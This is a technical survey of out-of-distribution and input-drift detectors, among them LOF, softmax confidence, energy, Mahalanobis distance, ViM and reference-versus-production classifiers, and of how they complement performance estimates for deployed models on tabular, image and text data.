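LOF ranks last in one comparison but ahead of nearest neighbours in the other, probably largely because the set-ups differed. Bouman and colleagues gave each detector the whole dataset, anomalies included, so anomalies close together could make one another look normal. Ding and colleagues fitted the detectors to normal records only, which is closer to how a monitor is fitted to reference data.

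Which detector works best also depends on the kind of anomaly. Bouman and colleagues classed 12 datasets as "local", meaning that their anomalies are sparse only compared with their surroundings. LOF had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on these datasets and 0.603 on the rest, where the extended isolation forest came first with 0.824. Ding and colleagues similarly criticise ADBench, the previous standard collection of 57 datasets, because its anomalies mostly resemble random noise added to all columns, which favours nearest-neighbour methods.

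The Gaussian mixture ensemble is the closest of these to Bishop's proposal. It averages the log-density from many models, each a sum of bell-shaped distributions, and was the best classical method in *MacrOData*, but slow. Only OutFormer had a better average rank (4.84). It is a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables that needs no fitting or tuning on a new dataset. An adaptation of TabPFN, another pretrained network, ranked third. It predicts each column from the others and flags records with large errors, which should suit cases like the impossible job history, since age limits how long anyone can have held a job. Neural detectors without this kind of pretraining mostly did worse than the classical methods, and *ICLAD* (2026) also cites studies in which they did not consistently beat strong classical ones.

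A detector's average performance over many datasets is a weak guide to its performance on any one of them. In *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), LOF had the highest AUROC of three detectors on a bank's marketing data, with 0.659 against 0.617 for the isolation forest and 0.607 for the one-class SVM. On a second dataset, LOF had the lowest of the three, with 0.767, while the other two had 0.964 and 0.983.

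These anomalies are frauds, faults and members of other classes, many of which may lie inside the support. *Unmasking the Chameleons* comes closer to the lender's problem. It used two databases of intensive-care patients, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180). When the unfamiliar patients came from the other database, LOF had an AUROC of 0.965 on eICU and 0.992 on MIMIC-IV. When patients over 70 were familiar and younger patients were unfamiliar, LOF's AUROC was 0.495 on eICU and 0.553 on MIMIC-IV. In this age test, none of the 24 detectors exceeded 0.52 on eICU or 0.57 on MIMIC-IV.

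A range check on age would have separated the two groups perfectly. For a detector that received age along with everything else, age would have been one of nearly 600 columns on eICU, most of them statistics such as the minimum heart rate over some period. The benchmark's explanation is that the groups may overlap heavily, and younger patients may look much like older ones on the other measurements. Whether a monitor should flag them then depends on whether age itself affects the outcome, which cannot be determined from the input columns.

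LOF can miss even a gross error in one column. When the researchers multiplied a randomly chosen column by 1,000, LOF had an AUROC of 0.905 on eICU and 0.869 on MIMIC-IV. Some of the misses may be values of zero, which multiplication leaves unchanged.

Density estimates can also fail. A normalizing flow, a neural network that learns the density of its inputs, separated the two databases perfectly when eICU was the familiar one. But when the familiar patients were those first admitted to MIMIC-IV's cardiovascular unit, its AUROC for detecting patients from other units was 0.32. It tended to give the unfamiliar patients a higher density than the familiar ones, so Bishop's rule would have flagged the wrong group.

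### A classifier that separates reference from production

The methods so far describe the reference data and then test each input against that description. Another approach uses the classifier from PAPE's second step, which estimates the probability h(x) that a record comes from production. If h(x) is close to 1 for a production record, then by the classifier's estimate hardly any reference records are like it.

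Suppose the lender has 10,000 reference records and a window of 2,000 production applicants, of whom 200 are aged 20 to 30. A single split at age 35 isolates those 200, so each gets h = 1. Irrelevant columns affect this method less than they affect a distance measure, because the classifier learns which columns separate the two datasets. The classifier can also detect unseen combinations of values if enough production records share them.

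An input can get a high h even when the reference data contain similar records. If a group makes up 1% of 10,000 reference records and half of 10,000 production records, its members get h = 5,000 / 5,100 = 0.98, although the reference data contain 100 people like them. The monitor should therefore also count the reference records that score at least as high. There are 100 in this example and none for the young applicants.

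The classifier needs a whole window of production data. If only one of 2,000 applicants is 25 years old, the classifier has almost nothing to learn from, while a range check flags her as soon as she applies. Each record's h should come from a classifier trained on other records, because a flexible classifier can memorise individual production records and give them all a value near 1. The lender also has to exclude columns such as the application number or date, because they identify every production record perfectly. The method requires one round of training per window, or several if the lender trains on part of the records and scores the rest in turn.

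The same classifier offers a second check, the average density ratio over the reference data. With q again the share of production inputs outside the reference support, averaging the exact ratio w(x) gives

E_ref[w(x)] = ∫ (p_prod(x) / p_ref(x)) p_ref(x) dx = ∫ p_prod(x) dx = 1 − q

Both integrals cover only the reference support, because reference records exist nowhere else. The reference density cancels, leaving the share of production inputs that fall inside the support. If all production inputs fall inside it, the average is 1.

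This is why the weights averaged 0.9 in the previous section's loan example. If the other 1,800 production applicants here have the same age mix as the reference records, an ideal classifier gives everyone aged 40 to 70 the value h = 1,800 / 11,800 = 0.153, and the weight is

w = (10,000 / 2,000) × 0.153 / 0.847 = 0.9

Rescaling the weights to average 1 would make each weight exactly 1, as if nothing had changed, and hide the missing 10%.

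The check is fragile even without rescaling. If the classifier returned 0.165 instead of 0.153, an error of about one percentage point, the average weight would be 0.99 and the missing share would appear to be about 1% instead of 10%. Counting the production records with h near 1 and no reference counterparts is more direct and also shows which applicants are affected.

An average weight below 1 can also come from a gap in the sample. Suppose people under 40 make up 0.02% of the reference distribution and half of production. They are inside the support, but a sample of 10,000 reference records has a 14% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the exact weights would average 0.5 over that sample. The lender would then have the same practical problem as if these applicants lay outside the support, because it would have no labelled records to check the model's confidence on them.

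## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from the model's internal features and outputs

Monitors for images and text usually compare the features that the model has learned, because the raw inputs are hard to compare directly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and shifting the picture by one pixel changes most of them. Two photographs of the same dog can be farther apart, number by number, than either is from a plain grey image. Text doesn't have a fixed set of columns to compare.

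In a neural network classifier, the layers turn an input x into a vector of features h(x), often 512 numbers or more. The last layer then computes one score, called a logit, for each class k:

z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Training shapes the features to separate the classes, so images of the same class get similar features even when their pixels differ. Distances between features are therefore more meaningful than distances between pixels.

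Training can also remove differences between inputs that a monitor would need. If two inputs have the same features, every detector that uses only those features gives them the same score, so no threshold can separate them. For example, a unit that computes max(0, age − 40) returns 0 for both a 40-year-old and a 25-year-old, so a lender that monitored only this unit would never flag a young applicant. Similarly, a network that tells cats from dogs by their ears and fur may compute the same features for a fox as for a dog.

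### Softmax confidence and energy

The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging inputs whose maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low:

S(x) = −max_k [exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)]

Confidence can rank inputs well even when its value is misleading. A network for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but the AUROC for telling noise from digits by confidence was still 0.90, because the network was even more confident about most digits.

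Used with CBPE, this detector mostly repeats information already in the estimate. CBPE counts a prediction with 55% confidence as nearly as likely to be wrong as right, whether or not a monitor flags it. The errors that distort the estimate come from unfamiliar inputs on which the model is highly confident, and MSP does not flag those. If the lender set the threshold to flag 5% of its reference applicants, MSP would flag people close to 45 but not the 25-year-olds.

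Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced confidence with a quantity called energy, which is higher for unfamiliar inputs:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level, which *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) describes as information that softmax normalises away. The logits (9, 4, 3) and (4, −1, −2) both give the first class a probability of 99.1%, but their energies are −9.0 and −4.0. Liu and colleagues show a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its confidence was 1.0 on one of these photographs and 0.99 on a picture of a house number from another collection, SVHN, but the energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

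With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, maximum softmax probability (MSP) passed 51% of unfamiliar images and the energy score passed 33%, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets. The energy score raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered it on two of the six datasets.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. However, adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy without changing the training loss, so the loss alone does not determine the energy. The method works to the extent that familiar inputs happen to produce larger logits. For a binary classifier with a single output, such as the loan model, energy is a function of the predicted probability, so it adds no information.

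Developers can use further training to create a gap in energy between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues trained their network to give familiar images low energy and a large collection of other images high energy. Afterward, only 3.3% of the unfamiliar test images passed as familiar. This method requires the developer to choose examples of unfamiliar inputs in advance, as Hein and colleagues did with noise images.

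### Mahalanobis distance and a small worked case

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features lie from those of each class. The detector needs the average features μ_c of every class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

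S(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little.

Suppose a network has two features, h₁ and h₂, and two classes, A and B. h₁ averages 1.5 in class A and −1.5 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. h₂ averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent and normally distributed. Since h₂ doesn't help separate the classes, the last layer gives it zero weight and computes the logits 1.5h₁ and −1.5h₁.

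Now compare a familiar input with features (1.5, 0.05) and a strange one with features (1.5, 0.5):

| Score | Familiar input | Strange input |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Energy | −2.26 | −2.26 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.25 | 25 |

At least 95% of familiar inputs have a squared distance below 6, so a threshold of 6 easily flags the strange input. Confidence and energy cannot detect it, because both depend only on the logits. If the network had given the strange input the features (1.5, 0.05), the distance would not have detected it either.

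Lee and colleagues justify the distance by noting that if the features of each class are normally distributed with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, since a softmax classifier's features can have any distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of a trained network in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and rejected normality for every class.

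Using earlier layers can recover some of the information that the last layer discards. Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 on images of house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) flagged 32% of the house numbers, distance in the last layer flagged 55%, and a weighted sum of distances from all layers flagged 91%. Lost information does not fully explain the last layer's lower rate, however, because slightly adjusting the pixels before scoring raised it to 92% without using earlier layers.

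### A subspace method

In many networks, familiar features vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Subspace methods measure how far an input departs from them. *ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines that departure with the logits:

1. Shift the features so that the logits no longer need the constants b_k.
2. Find the directions along which the training features vary most. Together these span the principal subspace.
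3. For a new input, compute the length r(x) of the part of its features that lies outside this subspace, called the residual.
4. Multiply r(x) by a constant α, chosen so that the average of αr(x) on the training data equals the average of the largest logit.
5. Treat αr(x) as the logit of an extra class, "unfamiliar", and use the softmax probability of that class as the score.

The score equals sigmoid(αr(x) + E(x)), which adds a scaled residual to the energy and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) accordingly describes the score as large when the residual is large and the logits are small.

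In the two-feature network, the principal subspace is the first feature alone, so the residual is the magnitude of the second. The largest logit averages 2.34 and the residual averages 0.080, which gives α = 29. The familiar input then scores 0.31 and the strange one scores more than 0.9999.

The developer has to choose the size of the subspace. If the subspace includes a direction in which unfamiliar inputs differ, the residual leaves out that direction. *In or Out?* (2023) states the underlying assumption that meaningful features lie in the principal subspace and that features of unfamiliar inputs also extend outside it.

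### Nearest neighbours among the features

Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption of normal distributions and applied the nearest-neighbour method to features. They scale each feature vector to length 1 and compare a new input with all the training images:

S(x) = distance from h(x)/‖h(x)‖ to its k-th nearest neighbour

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The scaling matters, since they found that plain distances between a standard classifier's features did not work well. To complement a performance estimate, a monitor should store reference inputs instead of training inputs.

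The table gives their averages for one network over five foreign datasets. FPR95 here is the share of foreign images that pass when 95% of familiar images pass, so lower is better.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.7% | 0.909 |
| Energy | 38.0% | 0.931 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 0.865 |
| Nearest neighbours | 29.2% | 0.946 |

The average for the Mahalanobis distance covers a wide range of results, from 9% of house-number images wrongly accepted as familiar to 84% of photographs of places. Changing how the network learned its features helped more than changing the detector. When Sun and colleagues used contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the FPR95 of nearest neighbours fell to 11.1%, compared with 16.5% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same features.

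### Recording the range of each neuron

A box monitor applies the range check to neurons instead of input columns. The developer runs the training inputs through the network and records, for each class, the smallest and largest value of every neuron in a chosen layer. In production, the monitor flags an input if any neuron's value falls outside its recorded range for the predicted class. In the two-feature network, the strange input's value of 0.5 on the second feature is five standard deviations from the average, so it would almost certainly fall outside the range.

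Like any range check, a box monitor misses unseen combinations of ordinary values. It also raises more false alarms as the number of neurons grows. With 5,000 recorded images per class and 512 independent neurons, about one familiar image in ten would exceed the maximum of at least one neuron. Widening the ranges by a margin reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs pass.

A box monitor without an adjustable margin only gives a yes or a no, so it has no AUROC. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) therefore left it out of a comparison of 19 other monitors on a digit classifier. The paper reports that no monitor did well on every kind of change. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, had the best AUROC for noisy images (0.89) but the worst possible one for images with inverted colours (0.00).

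Some of that disagreement may come from a reversed sign. Energy and the largest logit usually rank inputs in much the same order, yet their AUROCs add up to 1.00 on each of the five changes in the main comparison (0.82 and 0.18 on Japanese characters, for example). Two nearly identical scores produce this pattern when the sign of one is flipped. Testing a newly installed detector on a few obviously foreign inputs would show whether its score moves in the intended direction.

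### When a likelihood is higher for foreign images

Another approach uses generative models, many of which can compute the density of an image under the distribution they have learned. Bishop's rule would flag images with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, while images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the house numbers were more likely under the model by about 3,300 bits per image.

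Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing did the same with handwritten digits. The effect is not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

A simple case shows how this can happen to a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose a familiar input has 3,072 independent, normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while those of a foreign input have a standard deviation of 0.9. The log-density under the familiar distribution is

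log p(x) = constant − ½ Σ xᵢ²

The sum of squares averages 3,072 for familiar inputs and 2,488 for foreign ones, so the foreign log-density is higher by about 292 on average. But familiar inputs lie about 55.4 from the centre, give or take 0.7, and foreign ones about 49.9, so the two groups hardly overlap. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it is so small in 3,072 dimensions that familiar inputs almost never fall there.

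Nalisnick and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the house numbers, which have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary less. They approximate the difference in average log-density as

½ tr[H (Σ_foreign − Σ_familiar)]

where H is the curvature of the log-density at the shared mean and the two Σ are the covariances of the images. Since H is negative for the models they analyse, a smaller variance gives a higher density. Reducing the contrast of ordinary photographs raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts. The derivation assumes equal means and covers only a restricted type of flow, so it may not be the full explanation for other models. The flow in the intensive-care benchmark that gave patients from other hospital units a higher density than its own may have failed for a similar reason.

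One fix is to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. This would separate the two groups in the simple case, but it misses unfamiliar inputs with ordinary likelihoods. Density of states estimation extends the idea by checking how common the values of several model statistics are on familiar data. Another approach divides the likelihood by that of a more general model, which cancels out features that make any image likely, such as a flat background.

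Two other fixes that Nalisnick and colleagues mention are training on examples of unfamiliar images and using an ensemble with a score that accounts for disagreement between its models. When they simply averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models, the house numbers still received higher likelihoods than images like those in the training data.

### 21 detectors on 56 networks

Developers often choose a detector from published rankings, most of which use one standard network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested how well such rankings carry over to differently trained networks. The study ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. It measured AUROC on eight foreign datasets, ranging from classes that resemble those in ImageNet to handwritten digits.

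The kind of foreign data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than the choice of network or detector alone. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing the energy, had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely between networks. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, came second at 6.5, and its results varied less.

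Detection AUROC tended to rise with network accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2% (correlation 0.38). Above that level the correlation was −0.08, so more accurate networks were no better at detection and possibly slightly worse.

The detectors also differed on familiar images that the network had misclassified. MSP separated correctly classified familiar images from foreign ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but its AUROC fell to 0.677 for misclassified familiar images. GRAM had an AUROC of 0.897 in both cases. GRAM's consistency is an advantage for a monitor that accompanies CBPE, because difficult but familiar inputs belong in the estimate, and flagging them only reduces the share of inputs that the estimate covers.

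Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on a sample that included foreign images. A developer without such a sample should expect somewhat worse results.

### Near and far

Researchers call classes absent from training "near" if they resemble the training classes, as foxes resemble dogs, and "far" if they do not. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares detectors on both kinds, using several networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, an image transformer.

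| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.624 | 0.790 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.741 | 0.790 | 0.927 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.686 | 0.903 | 0.739 | 0.907 |
| ViM | 0.720 | 0.926 | 0.770 | 0.929 |

Every detector did worse on near classes. Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the five detectors on ResNet-50 but the best on near classes for ViT-B/16, which fits the finding that the detector has to suit the network.

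Shin and Kim attribute the gap to which features the inputs activate. A far input mostly fails to activate the features typical of its predicted class, whereas a near input activates them much as a familiar one would. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) instead places near inputs in the sparse regions between classes. Late in training, the features of each class gather tightly around their average, which is called neural collapse. *BootOOD* mixes features from two classes to create artificial unfamiliar examples for training.

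Shin and Kim's remedy leaves the classifier unchanged. For each class, they find the 16 directions in feature space that its images activate most strongly, measure the Mahalanobis distance within those directions, and add it to an existing detector's score. This raised the near AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. On ResNet-50, nearest neighbours improved from 0.686 to 0.753 and MSP from 0.760 to 0.793. With these two improved detectors, a near image would still score lower than a familiar one about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

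*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) requires retraining the network to learn a typical order of runner-up classes for each predicted class. It then flags inputs that break this order. In a comparison with 34 other methods, it came second at detecting inputs from unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes, behind a method that trains on real out-of-distribution images.

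### Familiar inputs in the foreign test set

Some poor results on near classes come from errors in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examined a test on scanned documents in which memos served as the unfamiliar class. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. Both the network's training data and the detector's reference set contained memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC also rose from 0.555 to 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest neighbours.

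Balachandran proposes testing for this error by comparing a classifier that is given labels for familiar and foreign inputs with detectors that are not. The classifier separates a leaked class almost perfectly, while the detectors do badly. The test flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and one of 32 clean cases. It also flagged one of 24 standard dataset pairs, which was clean but very hard, so this error seems uncommon in the usual image benchmarks.

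A different error has affected ImageNet benchmarks. According to Balachandran's summary, *In or Out?* found that more than half of the images in some widely used foreign test sets contain objects from familiar classes. A detector loses points for correctly treating such an image as familiar. *In or Out?* released NINCO, a set of hand-checked foreign images, which Shin and Kim use as one of their two near datasets.

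Object detection, where a network finds and labels objects in a picture, has the same problem. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found people and dining tables, both familiar classes, in the standard foreign images. They also found that a network made no prediction on up to 59% of the images in one foreign set. AUROC and FPR95 leave those images out, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs can score well even if the network misses most of the unfamiliar objects.

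### Prompts to language models

Large language models are trained on trillions of words, and their developers often do not disclose the data, so a company using such a model usually cannot tell whether a prompt resembles it. For estimating performance, it is more useful to compare the prompt with the labelled examples on which the company has evaluated the model and calibrated its confidence.

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customer messages into ten categories and has calibrated the model's confidence on 5,000 labelled English messages. Then messages in Portuguese arrive. The model has almost certainly learned from Portuguese text and may sort them well, but the company hasn't checked the model's confidence against labelled Portuguese messages. These messages are probably inside the training support but outside the reference support, so the monitor should flag them.

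The nearest-neighbour method applies directly. An embedding model converts each message into a vector, and the monitor measures the distance from a new message to its nearest neighbours among the 5,000. If the provider of the language model does not give access to its internal features, the company can use a separate embedding model, though the two models may differ in which messages they place close together. The monitor should embed only the customer's message, because long instructions shared by all prompts would make their vectors similar.

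A language model can also compute the likelihood of a prompt, often reported as perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Like a threshold on image likelihood, a threshold on perplexity can miss unusual inputs that are highly predictable, such as a message that repeats one word hundreds of times. Perplexity also reflects the model's whole training data. The company must therefore compare a message's perplexity with the range found in its own 5,000 messages and treat both unusually low and unusually high values as suspicious.

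Evidence from text classifiers suggests that a change of topic can be hard to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95, but its AUROC fell to 0.75 for unseen newsgroup topics and 0.61 when a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text received blog posts. Their models were small and are now old. Balachandran used RoBERTa, a newer language model but still far smaller than current ones, and left one newsgroup about Apple computers out of its training. Every detector that learned only from familiar messages had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60, while a simple classifier trained on labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar messages reached 0.88.

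Balachandran mainly tested a detector for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The detector switches off random sets of attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another, and measures how much the model's internal representation changes. Across 19 tests on seven datasets, it did not meaningfully improve on the Mahalanobis distance between ordinary embeddings, even though a classifier trained with labels could use its measurements to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly.

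In these tests, the embeddings contained the information needed to distinguish unfamiliar messages, but fitting a detector only to familiar messages did not reveal which differences mattered. The company also has no labels for unfamiliar messages, but it knows which messages come from production. If a new topic makes up a sizeable share of a window, the company can therefore use embeddings instead of columns to train the classifier that separates reference from production data.

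## The difference between an unfamiliar input and a wrong prediction

An input monitor checks whether an input resembles the reference data, not whether the model's prediction is right. Suppose the first lender lends to everyone for a while, so that it learns every outcome. The model gave all four applicants in this table a prediction with a confidence of 0.95:

| | The prediction was right | The prediction was wrong |
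|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A 65-year-old whom the model expected to repay repays. | A 65-year-old whom the model expected to repay defaults. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A 25-year-old whom the model expected to default defaults. | A 25-year-old whom the model expected to default repays. |

A range check on age flags both 25-year-olds but neither 65-year-old. A perfect error detector would flag the two applicants in the right-hand column. Confidence cannot distinguish between any of the four applicants.

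### Familiar but wrong

Some errors on familiar inputs are unavoidable. If 95% of 65-year-olds repay, a model that predicts from age alone will be wrong about one in 20 of them. Other errors occur because the model is too simple for the data, as in Kivimäki and colleagues' simulation, where average confidence failed for logistic regression.

The experiment used points drawn from nine clusters on a plane. Four clusters lay on a circle around the centre, and most of their labels were positive. The other five lay at the centre and far outside the circle, and nearly all of their labels were negative. The best possible classifier draws two concentric boundaries and predicts "positive" between them. The clusters were so symmetrical that no straight boundary helps. Logistic regression's accuracy matched the share of negative labels at every stage of the experiment, so it apparently predicted "negative"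 for every point.

The researchers changed only the mix of points, raising the share of hard ones (those from the four clusters on the circle) from 20% to 60%. This raised the share of positive labels from 20% to 48%. The accuracy of logistic regression fell to 51.8%, and the estimate from average confidence was off by 26.8 points. The calibrated logistic regression must have given nearly every point a 20% chance of being positive, which was right on average only before the shift. XGBoost was 87.0% accurate on the final mix, almost the same as the best possible classifier (87.1%).

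An ideal support monitor would flag nothing here, because about 20,000 of the 100,000 training points came from the hard clusters. The shift makes hard points three times as common and easy points half as common, so the density ratio never exceeds 3. A monitor that flags 5% of the reference data can therefore flag at most 15% of the production data, however it computes its score. PAPE suits this case better. With exact weights, it would raise the calibrated chance of a positive label from 20% to 48% and estimate the accuracy at about 52%.

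Concept shift also produces errors on familiar inputs, and PAPE cannot correct those. If a pension cut lowered the repayment rate of 65-year-olds from 95% to 75%, neither the flags nor the estimate would change, so the estimate for this group would be 20 points too high.

### Unfamiliar but right

Models often predict correctly on inputs that differ from their training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps. A network's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. The researchers see no clear point at which the photographs become out-of-distribution. If a monitor flags every photograph at twice the brightness, about four out of five of the flagged predictions are correct.

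Developers often design models to generalise beyond their training support. Some image networks respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture, and developers can train on altered copies of images to make a model less sensitive to those alterations. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) calls the range of distributions on which a model still works its generalisation set. This set can be much larger than the training support, but it depends on the model and the training method as well as the data, and it is hard to describe.

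Drift in the inputs can therefore be harmless. Białek and colleagues point out that it often has only a minimal effect on performance. It can even improve performance, as in the income example. The model's accuracy also rises when young applicants arrive in world A, where repayment follows the lender's curve down to age 20.

### Two objections to OOD detection

Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection has the wrong target. They want monitors to reject every input on which the model's prediction is wrong, and they call the remaining inputs the model's scope. To test OOD detection at its best, they simulated a perfect detector by using the known origin of each image. They ran it in 54 scenarios, which combined two networks, three collections of familiar images and nine kinds of unfamiliar images for each collection.

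When the foreign images came from new classes, every prediction on them was wrong, so every flag marked an error. Even then, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the scenarios, because the networks also made errors on familiar images. When the foreign images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed a larger share of the errors and also flagged many correct predictions.

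Suppose a network receives 10,000 original photographs and 10,000 at three times the brightness. At the error rates in the brightness figures, it gets 630 of the originals and 4,480 of the bright ones wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all the bright photographs and none of the originals. It would catch 88% of the errors, but 55% of its flags would fall on correct predictions.

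Researchers working on safety-critical systems also make this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitoring thresholds, considers a monitor good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input comes from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to vision-based landing, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for errors.

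Specialised detectors lose most of their advantage over plain confidence when the aim is to find errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods from four research fields on the same task. They ranked predictions by each method's score, discarded the lowest-ranked step by step, and averaged the error rate of the remaining predictions over all steps. The table gives this average for maximum softmax probability (MSP) and Mahalanobis distance, both on an image transformer. Lower is better.

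| Familiar data | Test data | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| ImageNet animals and objects | New subtypes of known classes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 4.9% |

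Maximum softmax probability, whether computed once or averaged over random variants of the network, was best or close to best on all ordinary test sets and on every shift that kept the same classes. Out-of-distribution detectors did best mainly on new classes from a completely different context. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no advanced method that consistently beat softmax confidence across medical datasets. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

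Rounding can make confidence look less useful than it is. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which makes them impossible to rank. On the ImageNet data in the table, Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the AUROC of confidence for detecting errors from 0.944 to 0.889. They recommend 64-bit arithmetic.

A good ranking is still not enough for a performance estimate, which needs calibrated scores.

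*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, arguing that most detectors do not measure whether an input is out-of-distribution. Confidence measures how sure the model is of its choice among known classes, and feature distance measures whether the model represents the input in an unusual way. Neither reveals an out-of-distribution input whose features match a known class, such as a fox that the model represents with the same features as a dog.

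To illustrate this, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Confidence-based scores also did poorly at separating unfamiliar photographs from ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The ImageNet photographs are familiar, but the network is unsure which object to name.

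Larger models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar features to estimate roughly how well any detector using those features could perform. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes.

They also warn that improving detection can make the model less accurate. Training a network to assign low confidence to a large collection of foreign images improved detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. A developer who wants the model to classify altered images correctly should therefore not train it to assign them low confidence.

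The argument about features and confidence does not apply to range checks on input columns or to the classifier that separates reference from production data. That classifier learns from the production inputs, so it can find differences that the monitored model does not use. It also estimates something close to the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, which is what Li and colleagues ask for.

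### What a flag needs to tell the user

A monitor that has to stop individual bad decisions should be judged by the errors it catches. A monitor that accompanies a performance estimate is instead meant to flag inputs that the reference data do not cover, whether or not the predictions on them are right. CBPE already allows for errors on familiar inputs, but it lacks evidence about these unfamiliar ones.

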